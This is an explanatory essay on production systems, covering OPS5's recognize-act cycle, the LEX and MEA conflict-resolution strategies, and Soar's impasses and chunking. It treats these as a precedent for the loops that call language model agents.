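# Recognize-act cycles in production systems as a precedent for language model agent loops

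## What is a production system, and what happens in one recognize-act cycle?

A production system is a computer program made up entirely of if-then rules that share one memory. Each rule, or production, has conditions to test against that memory and actions that change it. An interpreter finds the rules whose conditions hold, picks one, carries out its actions and starts over. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought production systems into artificial intelligence in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Psychologists used them to model human thinking, and engineers used them to build expert systems, which use written rules to do a specialist's job.

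It is puzzling that a production system can solve a problem in many sensibly ordered steps, because none of its rules plans anything, keeps a record of what it did last time, or points to the rule that should come next. Language models raise the same puzzle. A model that only turns a text into a continuation can carry out long pieces of work when a simple program calls it repeatedly. Some people hold that such a model merely reacts and therefore has no goals. Production systems can be used to test that inference because anyone can read their rules.

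### The parts and the cycle

OPS5, a production system language from Carnegie Mellon University, is a simple example. *OPS5 User's Manual* (Forgy, 1981) divides a program into production memory, which holds the rules, and working memory, which holds the current facts, goals and partial results. Every rule can read all of working memory. A rule means that whenever all its conditions are true of working memory at the same time, the system should do all the rule's actions in order.

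An entry in working memory (an "element") has a class name and some attributes with values, for instance a block whose colour is red and whose mass is 500 grams. It also has a time tag, a number that is higher for elements the interpreter created or changed more recently. A condition is a partial description of an element, so "a block, colour red" matches any red block, whatever its other attributes. A condition may contain a variable, which can match any value but must match the same value everywhere it appears in the rule. A negative condition holds only if no element in memory matches it.

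The interpreter then repeats three steps, which together make up the recognize-act cycle:

1. Match. The interpreter compares every rule with working memory. Each success is an instantiation, meaning the rule's name paired with the particular elements that satisfied its conditions. All the instantiations available at that moment form the conflict set.
2. Conflict resolution. A fixed procedure selects one instantiation. If there is none to select, the program stops.
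3. Act. The interpreter carries out the selected rule's actions, which usually add, delete or change elements, and goes back to the first step.

(The OPS5 interpreter in fact enters this loop at the second step and matches last, so that whenever it pauses, the conflict set agrees with what is in memory. The loop is the same.)

### One firing, from start to finish

Forgy gives the example of a rule named find-colored-block. Its first condition requires a goal element, an entry for an active goal to find a block of a certain colour. Its second condition requires a block of that colour. Both conditions use the same variable for the colour, so a goal to find a red block cannot match a blue one. The rule's first action makes a new element of class "result" that points to the block, and its second changes the goal's status from active to satisfied.

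Suppose working memory holds two red blocks, a blue block, and a goal to find a red block. The rule is Forgy's, but the blocks and time tags are made up for this example.

| Element | Before the firing | After the firing |
|---|---|---|
| block1, red | tag 1 | unchanged |
| block2, red | tag 2 | unchanged |
| block3, blue | tag 3 | unchanged |
| goal: find a red block | tag 4, active | tag 6, satisfied |
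| result: points to block2 | absent | tag 5, new |

Matching produces two instantiations of the one rule, the goal with block1 and the goal with block2. OPS5 ranks matches on more recent data higher, so it selects the one with block2. The interpreter makes the result element and then modifies the goal. To modify an element, OPS5 deletes the old version and adds an altered copy with a fresh time tag. The instantiation with block1 depended on the old, active version of the goal, so deleting that version removes the instantiation from the conflict set. The program therefore finds only one red block, although it contains no instruction to stop after the first.

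If this is the only rule, nothing matches on the next cycle and the interpreter halts. If another rule has a condition on result elements, such as a rule to pick up whatever block the result points to, that rule now matches and the interpreter continues. The goal is an ordinary entry in memory, and the rule tests it the same way it tests the block.

### Where the order of steps comes from

In a conventional program, the programmer writes statements in sequence and adds loops, branches and subroutine calls, and the machine tracks its position among them. OPS5 has no such position to track. It ignores the order in which the programmer entered the rules, doesn't group them into subroutines, and lets any rule fire at any time. The program's next step depends on which rules have conditions that currently match the data.

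Davis and King described the consequences of this design in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a survey first published in 1977. A pure production system has no program counter or stack, so anything the program needs to retain must go into the one shared store, where any rule can read it. On every cycle, the interpreter uses the entire contents of that store to determine what to do next, so a change anywhere in it can redirect the system within a single cycle. In a procedural program, the current procedure determines the next step, usually from a few variables. OPS5 departs a little from the pure design because its interpreter also records which instantiations have already fired, and no rule can read that record.

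A two-rule program that Davis and King adapted from Newell's work shows how rules can fire in sequence without explicit instructions for their order. One rule adds the symbol BB to memory if it finds DD and an expression that begins with EE. The other adds CC and DD if it finds XX. At the start, memory contains XX and an expression beginning with EE, but no DD, so only the second rule can fire. It adds DD to memory, which allows the first rule to match on the next cycle, even though neither rule mentions the other. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, lists this chaining among the common assumptions of cognitive architectures, which are theories of the fixed machinery of a mind, usually expressed as a programming language.

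At least in small cases, rules that keep no record of earlier cycles can still work in sequence, because working memory persists and each firing changes it in a way that satisfies the conditions for another. Much of the foresight in a hand-written production system comes from the programmer, who chose those conditions so that the rules would chain in a useful way.

### Making the match affordable

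Matching is slow if the interpreter compares every rule with every element of working memory on every cycle. Forgy (1982), in *Rete*, noted that some systems spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on matching. His Rete algorithm relies on one firing usually changing only a few elements. Before the program runs, a compiler turns the conditions of all the rules into a network of small tests, and rules that need the same test can share it. The interpreter then feeds in only the changes to working memory, each marked with a plus sign for an addition or a minus sign for a deletion. Points in the network where two conditions meet store the partial matches found so far, such as an active goal for which no suitable block has turned up. When the block arrives, the network joins it to the stored goal and outputs a new instantiation. The time for one firing grows with the logarithm of the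 number of rules in the best case and in proportion to that number in the worst. Forgy warned that the method is inefficient when most of working memory changes on each cycle. The algorithm does not change which rules match, and the interpreter could always recompute the stored partial matches from working memory.

### From string rewriting to a theory of thinking

The logician Emil Post introduced productions in 1943. He treated the formulas of a logical system as strings of symbols, with rules for which string "produces" which. His scheme reduces to rewriting, in which a rule permits replacing one stretch of a string, say XYZ, with another, XWZ. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Post production system*, Post and A. A. Markov used it in 1947 to construct the first rewriting systems whose "word problem" is unsolvable, which means that no general procedure can tell whether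 one string can be converted into another. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) traces the development of these ideas from Post's productions to present-day software.

A set of rewriting rules specifies which changes are allowed, but not which to make when several rules apply. In work from 1954, Markov resolved this by ranking the rules and always applying the highest-ranked one that fits. Sumers and colleagues give the example of dividing by five, with numbers written as strokes. The top rule removes five strokes from the right of a marker and adds one stroke to the left. Starting from eleven strokes, it applies twice and leaves two strokes on the left, the quotient, and one on the right, the remainder. Ranked rules can compute anything that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can. As Davis and King point out, production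 systems and ordinary programs are therefore equal in formal power, and the choice between them depends on what each makes easy to write.

Newell wanted a notation for how people solve problems. Post's conditions had referred to strings, but Newell and Simon let theirs refer to goals and the state of the world. *Human Problem Solving* (1972) includes a small example, a thermostat written in a few rules. In the same book, they argued that production systems model human problem solving well because something very like a production system generates it. They called this a "strong premonition" and said they could not prove it. In 1973 Newell modelled a task in which people memorize a few symbols and then judge, as fast as they can, whether a new symbol was among them. Davis and King report that writing the competing theories as sets of productions led him to a new hypothesis, that certain differences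 in response time came from decoding the remembered symbols rather than searching through them. This supports using productions to state theories precisely, but it is weak evidence that the brain runs on them, and Davis and King left that question open.

### The agent loop, and the word "reactive"

A language model reads a text, called its context, and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each token from the probabilities it assigns to what might come next. The context has a limited length. The model stops when it finishes its text, so developers surround it with ordinary software, called a harness, that calls it repeatedly in an agent loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in OpenAI's programming tool Codex. The harness combines the user's request with its own instructions into a context and calls the model. The model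 returns either a message for the user or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out any requested action, appends the output to the text and calls the model again, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a message for the user. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes such a loop as common to all AI agents. Every request in Codex is stateless, meaning that the harness sends the conversation so far each time, or a condensed version once it grows too long, and does not rely on the server to have kept it. The loop resembles OPS5 in that a component without a memory of its own responds to a store of text, its response changes the store, and the cycle repeats. Sumers and colleagues go further and treat the model itself as a kind of probabilistic production system.

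Here, a component is reactive if its present input alone determines its response, with nothing remembered between activations. An activation is one firing of a rule or one call to a model. The rule find-colored-block is reactive because the same goal and the same block lead to the same two actions, however often the rule has fired before. This fits the history of production systems, which, as Langley recounts, combined theories of problem solving with the behaviourist idea of stimulus and response. A model call in a stateless loop is also reactive, but the context determines only the probabilities of the possible continuations, and sampling selects among them.

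The definition doesn't limit what the input may contain, so a goal written to memory a thousand cycles ago is part of the present input if it is still there. The word may also apply to a component without applying to the system around it. If an OPS5 program contains the production find-colored-block, its response to a red block depends on whether something earlier left an active goal to find one.

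## How does an OPS5 program stay on one task?

The first condition of find-colored-block ties the rule to a goal but doesn't determine when it fires. In a sizable program, many rules match at once, some because of work left over from many cycles earlier, and the interpreter fires only one. Whether the program finishes one job before starting another depends on how the interpreter chooses that rule.

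OPS5 has two procedures for choosing which rule to fire next, LEX and MEA. LEX is the default, and the user can switch with a one-line command. The choice covers the whole program, since OPS5 cannot apply different strategies to different sets of rules, according to LispWorks' *KnowledgeWorks and Prolog User Guide*. Neither procedure refers to goals. According to the abstract of a February 1981 paper on OPS5, reproduced in HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, the language has no problem-solving strategy of its own, but users can build one with its conflict resolution procedure.

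Both procedures depend on time tags, and no two elements share a tag. A modified element gets a new tag, so an old goal counts as new again as soon as a rule changes anything in it. The interpreter carries out a rule's actions one at a time, so the element made by the last action is the newest. A programmer who wants the program to pursue goal A before goal B can therefore have a rule make B first and A last.

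### LEX

The name is short for "lexicographic", since LEX compares lists of tags roughly as a dictionary compares words. It narrows the conflict set in four steps:

1. Refraction. The interpreter discards every instantiation that has already fired. If none remain, the program stops.
2. Recency. For each remaining instantiation, the interpreter lists the tags of the matched elements from newest to oldest and compares the lists position by position. The higher tag at the first difference wins. If one list runs out before any difference appears, the longer list wins.
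3. Specificity. If there is still a tie, the interpreter counts the tests in each rule's conditions and prefers the rule with more of them.
4. Arbitrary choice. If even that leaves a tie, the interpreter picks any of the tied instantiations.

An instantiation with tags 9 and 4 beats one with tags 9, 3 and 2, but loses to one with tags 9, 4 and 2.

Refraction prevents a simple kind of endless loop. In early production systems, Forgy writes, the interpreter could go on firing one rule on the same data indefinitely. A rule that only prints a message leaves memory as it was, so if it was the best match in this cycle it will be the best match in the next. (Language model loops can get stuck repeating themselves too.)

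When applying refraction, OPS5 counts an instantiation as the same one only if it has the same rule and the same list of elements with the same tags, and has stayed in the conflict set without a break. The last requirement is for rules with negative conditions. For example, a rule might print "all quiet" when there is an active goal to log signals and no signal in memory. The rule fires once, then stops matching when a signal arrives. If another rule later deletes the signal, the "all quiet" rule matches the same goal element again, and it may fire a second time because the match lapsed in between.

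Refraction doesn't stop every loop. Suppose a rule for logging signals also keeps a running count in its goal element. Updating the count gives the goal element a new time tag, so the same rule with the same signal forms a new instantiation, and the program can count one signal forever.

Recency is the main thing that keeps an OPS5 program on one task. A rule that fires usually adds something new to memory, and rules that match the new element then rank above rules that match only old ones. UT Austin's *Conflict Resolution*, a course note on OPS5, calls this a "depth-first" bias, meaning the program pursues one line of work before it returns to the alternatives. In Forgy's terms, once a program has begun a subtask, leftovers from earlier tasks are unlikely to distract it.

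OPS5 prefers more specific rules because a rule with more demanding conditions applies in fewer situations, so it is more likely to be appropriate when it does apply. Brachman and Levesque's lecture slides, *KR & R* (2005), give the example of one rule that concludes from "bird" that an animal can fly and another that concludes from "bird" and "penguin" that it cannot. If the program fires a single rule and stops, preferring the more specific one gives the right answer. But an OPS5 program keeps cycling, and specificity affects only the order in which the rules fire. The general rule is still in the conflict set after the penguin rule has fired, so it will fire later and add the wrong conclusion unless the programmer gives it a negative condition or has the penguin rule remove something it needs.

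Forgy claims that refraction, recency and specificity together make it easy to add rules to an existing program and have them fire at the right time, and to imitate loops and subroutine calls. For the full defence he refers to the chapter *Production System Conflict Resolution Strategies* (McDermott and Forgy, 1978). McDermott and Forgy judge a strategy by its sensitivity, meaning how well the program responds to the demands of its environment, and its stability, meaning how well the program maintains continuity in what it does. The two can conflict, because a program that responded to every new element at once might never finish anything, while one that always finished what it had begun could respond too late to something urgent.

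### MEA

LEX gives no special weight to any of the elements that a rule matches. MEA adds one comparison, right after refraction. The interpreter compares the elements that match each rule's first condition and keeps only the instantiations in which that element is newest. If more than one remains, it compares the recency of their other elements, then the number of tests, and finally makes an arbitrary choice, as in LEX. (OPS5 doesn't allow a rule to begin with a negative condition, so there is always a tag to compare.)

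By convention, programmers put a goal in the first position, so the newest first element is the newest goal. The program works on that goal as long as some unfired rule for it matches. When a rule marks the goal satisfied, the rules that tested for it stop matching, and the program moves to the next newest goal. This is much like a subroutine returning to the routine that called it, except that OPS5 doesn't store a place to return to, because the older goal is still in memory.

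"MEA" stands for means-ends analysis, a method of problem solving that Newell and Simon had studied, in which the solver sets up a subgoal to remove whatever stands between the present situation and the goal. LispWorks reprints part of an OPS5 program for a classic puzzle of this kind, in which a monkey needs a ladder to reach some bananas. Three of its rules, paraphrased, are:

- If the goal is to hold an object and the object hangs from the ceiling, make a goal to move the ladder to the spot beneath it.
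- If the goal is to move a light object to some place and the object is elsewhere, make a goal to hold that object.
- If the goal is to hold a hanging object, the ladder is beneath it, and the monkey is on the ladder with empty hands, grab the object and mark the goal satisfied.

All three rules begin by testing for a goal. A goal to hold the bananas leads to a goal to move the ladder, which leads to a goal to hold the ladder. MEA favors rules that match the newest goal, and the program returns to older goals as other rules satisfy the newer ones. No single rule contains the whole sequence that a person would call the monkey's plan. R1, the expert system that configured Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, also had rules that began by testing for the current task.

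Forgy makes a stronger claim for MEA than for LEX. Under MEA, he writes, the system "cannot be distracted from its current task."

### One program under both strategies

A small program with four rules shows the difference. Each rule tests for its goal first, and all but find-colored-block are made up for this example. At the start, memory holds an active goal to log signals (tag 1), a red block (tag 2) and an active goal to store a red block (tag 3).

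| Rule | Conditions, in order | Actions, in order |
|---|---|---|
| start-search | an active goal to store a block of some colour | make an active goal to find a block of that colour; make a signal from a sensor |
| find-colored-block | an active goal to find a block of some colour; a block of that colour | make a result that points to the block; mark the find goal satisfied |
| store-block | an active goal to store a block; a result | mark the store goal satisfied |
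| log-signal | an active goal to log signals; a signal | print the signal |

(A working program would also move the block. The signal stands for any piece of news that has nothing to do with storing blocks.)

In cycle 1 only start-search matches, because there is no find goal, result or signal yet. The rule makes the find goal (tag 4) and then the signal (tag 5).

Cycle 2 begins with three instantiations in the conflict set.

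| Instantiation | Tags in the order of the conditions | Tags from newest to oldest |
|---|---|---|
| start-search | 3 | 3 |
| find-colored-block | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| log-signal | 1, 5 | 5, 1 |

Both strategies discard start-search because it has already fired on this goal. LEX then compares the lists in the last column. The signal, with tag 5, is the newest element in memory, so LEX picks log-signal. MEA starts by comparing the first number in each row of the middle column. The find goal has tag 4 and the logging goal has tag 1, so MEA picks find-colored-block without comparing the signal's tag.

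| Cycle | Under LEX | Under MEA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start-search makes the find goal (4) and the signal (5) | the same |
| 2 | log-signal prints the signal | find-colored-block makes a result (6) and marks the find goal satisfied (7) |
| 3 | find-colored-block makes a result (6) and marks the find goal satisfied (7) | store-block marks the store goal satisfied (8) |
| 4 | store-block marks the store goal satisfied (8) | log-signal prints the signal |
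| 5 | no unfired instantiation remains, and the program halts | the same |

Under LEX, log-signal still matches in cycle 3, but refraction rules it out, so find-colored-block fires. Its result then allows store-block to match. Under MEA, cycle 3 has two unfired instantiations, store-block and log-signal. Store-block fires because the store goal has tag 3 and the logging goal has tag 1. A rule for the logging goal fires only when no rule for a newer goal can.

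Both runs fire the same four instantiations and leave the same contents in memory, so the interruption under LEX only delays the storage task by one cycle. The delay could be much longer if log-signal, after printing, also read another signal from an input file into memory. Each signal would then be the newest element, so LEX would select log-signal every cycle, and the program would not get to the block until the signals stopped. Under MEA, the program would find and store the block first.

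LEX's choice in this example also depends on the order in which start-search makes the find goal and the signal, which has nothing to do with either task. If start-search made the signal first, the two elements would swap tags, find-colored-block would match the newest element, and LEX would fire the rules in the same order as MEA.

### Changing one part at a time

Without refraction, LEX repeats cycle 2 forever. Printing changes nothing in memory, so log-signal remains the best match in every later cycle. MEA without refraction gets further, finding the block in cycle 2. In cycle 3, start-search and store-block tie on the store goal, and store-block wins because it also matches another element. Once the block is stored, the program prints the same signal forever.

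If memory lacks element 3, the goal to store a red block, no rule fires under either strategy and the program halts at once. Memory still holds the red block and an active goal to log signals, but no rule tests for a block alone, and there is no signal to log.

If memory contains a blue block as well as the red one and the store goal specifies blue, the same four rules lead the program to the blue block. Start-search copies the colour from the store goal into the find goal, and find-colored-block matches only a block of that colour. None of the rules mentions red or blue, so changing the colour in the store goal is enough to redirect the program.

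If the store goal specifies blue and there is only a red block, start-search fires, log-signal prints, and the program halts with the store and find goals still active. OPS5 lets the user add an element at the terminal and restart the program. If the user adds a blue block, find-colored-block fires on the existing find goal, and store-block then completes the job.

The rules' goal conditions matter as much as the goals. If a programmer deleted the goal condition from find-colored-block but kept the action that makes a result, the rule would make a result for every block in memory, even if no goal called for a block.

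What this program works on therefore depends on the goal elements, the rules that test for them and the selection procedure. A goal has no effect unless a rule tests for it, and a rule that tests for a goal cannot fire while that goal is absent. Even with suitable goals and rules, the selection procedure can determine whether the program ever reaches the goal, as the version with the stream of signals shows. To inspect the parts separately, the user can list every active goal with one OPS5 command and use another to print the name of each rule as it fires, with the tags of the elements it matched.

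This example also supports Forgy's claim that new rules are easy to add. A programmer could add a fifth rule, give-up, whose only condition is an active find goal and whose action marks that goal failed. If there is a block of the right colour, find-colored-block and give-up both match the find goal, but find-colored-block also matches the block, so it takes precedence. It then marks the goal satisfied, and give-up no longer matches. If there is no such block, give-up is the only rule that matches the find goal, and MEA fires it in cycle 2. The programmer doesn't have to change the other four rules or write a test for the absence of a block.

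### Can MEA really not be distracted?

The claim is true of programs that follow the convention. MEA identifies the task only by the newest element in first position, and there are several ordinary ways for that element not to be the goal the programmer intended.

Even under MEA, a program can leave its current task because of the order of a rule's conditions. If log-signal tested for the signal first and the logging goal second, its first element in cycle 2 would have tag 5, and MEA would pick it over find-colored-block. LEX picks log-signal in either case because it sorts the tags. A program can also leave its task when a rule changes an old goal. If a rule adds a note to a goal from fifty cycles ago, that goal becomes the newest in memory, and its rules can displace those for the current subgoal. A rule can also make a new goal, which takes precedence over the one the program was pursuing.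 And if no unfired rule matches for the current goal, the interpreter turns to the next newest goal without recording that it has left anything unfinished. This happens in the example when the store goal specifies blue and there is no blue block.

Some interruptions are useful. A program that controls machinery should respond to a fire alarm before it finishes its current task. If the programmer makes the alarm the first condition of the alarm rule, the rule will fire under MEA before rules for older goals. OPS5 does resist distraction, as Forgy describes, but the programmer decides what may interrupt the program, partly by ordering the conditions in its rules.

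Others thought this was a poor way to express control. LispWorks's product KnowledgeWorks has a separate mechanism for passing control between groups of rules, which the company describes as much clearer and more powerful than relying on MEA alone. LispWorks was selling the alternative, but its objection has some force, because someone who reads log-signal cannot tell from the rule alone that swapping its two conditions would change when it fires. Brachman and Levesque make a similar complaint about a related technique, in which a programmer puts a control element such as "phase 1" at the head of a group of rules and adds a general rule that changes it to "phase 2" when no other rule applies. This imitates the control structures of ordinary languages, but they think complex control is still difficult to write. Georgeff, in *A Framework for Control in Production Systems*, went further and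 proposed that programmers specify control directly, independently of conflict resolution. He argued that this would preserve the modularity and flexibility that are the reason for using rules, and that existing schemes lost some of these advantages.

These complaints are about convenience and clarity, and they don't show that goal elements and recency fail to keep a program on its task. Later rule engines kept parts of the scheme. W3C's *Conflict Resolution Strategies* describes the standard strategy of ILOG JRules, a commercial engine, as refraction, then a numerical priority for each rule, then recency. Because priority is applied before recency, a programmer can set a rule's precedence directly instead of arranging time tags.

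### Rules that add rules

The rules in the example stay the same throughout the run, but Forgy describes an action called build that lets a running program add a new rule to production memory. This action is available in the versions of the interpreter written in LISP. The interpreter copies the new rule's text as written, except for parts the programmer has marked with a special operator, which it replaces with current values.

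Suppose the search for a blue block fails. A rule could respond by building another rule, with "blue" filled in, that marks any later goal to store a blue block as failed. The next time such a goal appears, the strategy in force chooses between the new rule and start-search. The new rule gets no precedence for being new, because time tags belong to working memory elements, not rules. Both rules match the same goal, so the new one is chosen for its specificity if it makes one more test than start-search by checking that the colour is blue.

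A program can add rules in this way, but OPS5 has no action for deleting them, so the user must do that with a command at the terminal. The version of the interpreter written in the programming language BLISS compiles all the rules before the program starts and has no build action. Where build is available, a programmer still writes the rule that builds new ones, but the new rules can depend on what happened during the run. Someone who wants to know why the program does not look for a blue block may then have to read rules that were not in the original program.

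## What did Soar and ACT-R add to the recognize-act cycle?

In OPS5, choosing which rule to fire is the same as choosing what to do next, and a programmer can express a preference between steps only indirectly, through how the rules are written. Soar and ACT-R each changed how the system makes that choice. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) calls them the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures.

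Newell began work on Soar around 1980 with two of his students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996, *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*). They built it on top of OPS5. A version described in 1987 had about 255 kilobytes of source code, of which 100 were OPS5 code that they had kept or modified (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987, *Soar*).

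### Rules that advise instead of acting

The unit of action in Soar is the operator, such as moving a block, turning a robot or adding two numbers. Laird distinguishes three things a system needs to know about an operator: when it is possible, how it compares with the alternatives, and how to carry it out. Soar puts each of these in separate rules. An OPS5 rule combines when an action is possible and how to carry it out, as its conditions and actions, and OPS5 chooses between matching rules by recency and specificity.

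Laird's example is a robot arm that has to build a tower of blocks at a certain spot. A proposal rule fires once for each clear block that sits on another block and proposes an operator to move that block to the table. An evaluation rule rejects any proposed operator that would take a block off the unfinished tower. Once Soar has selected one of the operators, an application rule sends the command to the arm.

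Since a proposal or evaluation rule only contributes information, the interpreter doesn't need to choose among rules. Every matching instantiation fires, in parallel with the others, and refraction is the only part of OPS5's conflict resolution that remains. The choice is now among operators, and rules influence it by creating preferences, small data structures that mark an operator as acceptable (that is, a candidate), better or worse than another, best, worst, rejected, or indifferent. A fixed decision procedure uses these preferences to select one operator. It drops the rejected candidates, then those that are worse than another candidate, then everything but the best if any are marked best, and so on. If several candidates remain, it picks one at random only if they are marked indifferent, meaning that the choice among them doesn't matter.

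The procedure contains no knowledge of any task, and a programmer can change what Soar does by adding one evaluation rule without changing the rest. In Soar, a programmer could write a separate rule for the priority that depended on the order of log-signal's conditions in OPS5, and a reader would find it there.

### One decision cycle

Soar repeats five phases:

1. Input. New data from sensors, and anything the program has retrieved from long-term memory, enter working memory.
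2. Elaboration. Rules fire that draw conclusions about the situation, propose operators and evaluate them. One firing may allow others, so this goes on in rounds until no rule has anything to add.
3. Selection. The decision procedure selects an operator, or finds that it can't.
4. Application. Rules that test for the selected operator fire and change working memory.
5. Output. Soar sends any commands to the motors or to other software.

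One decision therefore involves many rule firings. In R1-Soar, a partial rebuild of the expert system R1, the average was about eight. Newell and colleagues report that elaboration usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, and they capped it at about a hundred.

The rules of the second and fourth phases differ in how long their results last. Suppose an elaboration rule concludes that block C is clear because nothing is on it. If block B lands on C, the rule no longer matches, and Soar withdraws the conclusion. Soar also withdraws proposals and preferences when their rules stop matching, so a robot's proposal to move forward disappears when an obstacle comes into range. The results of application rules stay until another rule removes them, because carrying out an operator often destroys the conditions that allowed it. For example, B can move onto C only while C is clear, so if Soar withdrew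 the result once C was covered, B would never stay there. The Soar Manual's *The Soar Architecture* calls the temporary kind of support i-support, for instantiation, and the lasting kind o-support, for operator. Soar determines which kind applies from the form of the rule. A rule that tests the selected operator and proposes no new one produces lasting changes.

In OPS5, everything a rule adds stays in memory until some rule deletes it, so the programmer has to think of every conclusion that a change might overturn. Soar removes overturned conclusions automatically, but it doesn't do this for changes made by operators.

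The 1987 version did this less directly. Its rules could only add to working memory, so a move in a sliding-tile puzzle took two rules. One created a new state with the moved tile, and the other copied over the tiles that had not moved. The system itself removed outdated items.

### A tie in the blocks world

If the preferences don't determine which operator to select, Soar reaches an impasse. It then creates a substate, a new problem context for resolving the impasse.

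The Soar Manual uses a task with three blocks, A, B and C, that start side by side on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Any block can go on either of the other two, so there are six operators at the start. The manual's program marks them all as indifferent, and Soar picks one at random. As a constructed variation, suppose the programmer leaves out the indifference preferences and no other rule compares the operators. Suppose also that working memory holds a description of the finished tower, and that an elaboration rule marks a block as "in place" if it is where it belongs in that tower and every block under it is in place too. At the start, only C is in place.

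The six operators tie, so Soar creates a substate that records the kind of impasse, lists the tied operators and links back to the original state. Rules match there as they do in the original state. Some of them propose an operator to evaluate each tied candidate, and mark these new operators as indifferent so that they don't tie too. No rule can carry out an evaluation in one step, which causes another impasse, so Soar creates a second substate below the first. There it applies the candidate to an imagined copy of the blocks, without moving the blocks on the table.

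One more rule gives a "best" preference to any operator that puts a new block in place when Soar simulates it. In this run, Soar happens to try moving B onto C last.

| Operator tried in imagination | Effect on the blocks in place | Preference created |
|---|---|---|
| A onto B | none, since B is not in place | none |
| A onto C | none | none |
| B onto A | none | none |
| C onto A | C is no longer in place | none |
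| C onto B | C is no longer in place | none |
| B onto C | B comes into place | best |

The new preference concerns the original state, so it counts as a result of the substate. The decision procedure always begins with the highest state, and there it can now select B onto C. That ends the impasse. Soar deletes both substates and everything in them apart from the result. (If it had tried B onto C first, it would have stopped there and left the other five untried.)

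Chunking then adds a rule. Soar goes back through the rules that fired on the way to the result and collects the facts they tested in the original state. Those facts become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. Variables replace the labels that stood for particular blocks. In this example, the rule would mark an operator as best if it would put one block on another, the finished tower has the first directly on the second, and the second is in place. The names A, B and C don't appear because no rule tested them.

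After the move, Soar has three possible operators: A onto B, B onto A, and B back to the table. The new rule matches A onto B, so there is no tie, and the next move completes the tower. Newell and colleagues measured the same effect in the eight puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame. On one puzzle, Soar examined 20 positions without chunking, 15 on its first run with chunking, and 10 on its second. It examined 16 on that puzzle when it had practised on a different one instead.

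Unlike OPS5's build action, chunking doesn't depend on a programmer to write a rule that does the building.

Newell and colleagues note that flaws in an evaluation carry over into the chunks learned from it. If the programmer had given credit for any block sitting directly on the correct one, moving A onto B first would have looked as good as moving B onto C, even though A would have to come off again before B could move. Chunking would have stored that mistake as a rule. Newell and colleagues also list recovery from overgeneral chunks among the things Soar could not yet do. According to Laird, a recent reimplementation of chunking is designed to prevent overgeneral rules. It still requires that the decisions in a substate always come out the same way, so Soar doesn't learn chunks from decisions based on numerical preferences.

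Events outside can also end an impasse. Laird describes an agent that is weighing which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one. The proposals for the missing blocks lapse, one operator remains, and Soar selects it and drops the substate. In such a case it learns nothing, since no reasoning settled the matter. (Soar also discards a substate and starts a new one if facts on which its lasting conclusions relied have changed.)

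### How many kinds of impasse?

Newell and colleagues list four kinds and Laird lists three, with the older categories partly merged and partly split.

| What goes wrong | Name in 1987 | Name in Laird's overview |
|---|---|---|
| Several candidates, too few preferences to separate them | tie | operator tie/conflict |
| Preferences contradict each other | conflict | operator tie/conflict |
| The current choice is rejected and there is nothing to replace it | rejection | state no-change |
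| No rule proposes an operator | no-change | state no-change |
| An operator is selected, but rules can't complete it | no-change | operator no-change |

Most of the change follows from a simpler decision procedure. In 1987, Soar selected a problem space (a set of operators and the states they can produce), then a state within it, then an operator. At each step, candidates could tie or the only candidate could be rejected. The current version selects only operators. The entry in the third row of the right-hand column is based on the Soar Manual, which classifies a state whose candidates have all been rejected as a state no-change.

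The manual isn't consistent with itself either. Its overview lists three kinds of impasse, and its detailed section lists four: tie, conflict, no-change and "constraint failure". The last arises when rules mark two operators as required at once, or one operator as both required and prohibited. The 1987 preferences did not include "required" or "prohibited".

A Soar rule that responds to an impasse has to test which of these types it is, because the right response varies. For instance, an operator no-change may mean only that a robot's arm is still moving, in which case the agent should usually wait.

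### Do all goals arise from impasses?

The 1987 work on Soar has a section headed "All goals arise to cope with impasses" and lists a version of this claim among its eleven closing hypotheses. Newell and colleagues called the automatic creation of subgoals Soar's most novel feature. The claim would distinguish Soar sharply from OPS5, in which a programmer decides which rules create goals and when.

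Soar's design at that time supports part of the claim. Rules could create preferences about problem spaces, states and operators, but not about goals. Only the system could create a goal, and it did so only at an impasse.

The exception is the first goal. When Soar's designers recorded a run on the eight puzzle, its memory already held a goal named solve-eight-puzzle, along with the starting and desired arrangements of the tiles. They write that Soar should eventually acquire such knowledge from the outside world, and that until it can, they simply put it in. The claim that all subgoals arise from impasses is consistent with their text, but those subgoals serve a goal that a person supplied.

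Soar also supplied very little of a subgoal's content. At a tie, it recorded the tie, where it occurred and which candidates were involved. Rules then had to turn this record into a task Soar could work on, such as finding which move brings a tile closer to its proper cell.

Later accounts of Soar use the word "goal" more loosely. Laird says that working memory includes the agent's goals and that these have no predefined structure, which makes them much like the goal elements of OPS5. He prefers "substate" to "subgoal" for what an impasse creates. The Soar Manual's blocks-world program has no goal in working memory. Soar moves blocks at random until one rule recognizes the finished tower and halts the program.

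### Hill climbing without a hill-climbing program

The second strong claim is that "the basic problem-solving methods arise directly from knowledge of the task." These are the weak methods, general ways to search for a solution when little is known about the problem. Normally a programmer writes each method as a procedure, and the system picks one to run. Laird and Newell argued in 1983 that Soar needed no such procedures. They called the result a "universal weak method", meaning that Soar would behave according to whichever weak method suited its knowledge.

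Hill climbing, the simplest case, means repeatedly taking whichever next step gives the most improvement. A conventional program for this would generate all the next states, score them, move to the best and loop. For the eight puzzle, Newell and colleagues gave Soar a way to score a move and a rule that prefers operators leading to better scores. A move scores 1 if it puts a tile in its proper cell, −1 if it takes one out, and 0 if the tile is out of place both before and after. At the first position the possible moves tie, so Soar evaluates each in a substate, prefers the one with the highest score and makes it. At the next position the moves there tie again, and Soar repeats the process. Soar makes the same sequence of moves as a hill-climbing program would, but no rule contains the loop, and Soar generates the states in the course of many separate subgoals.

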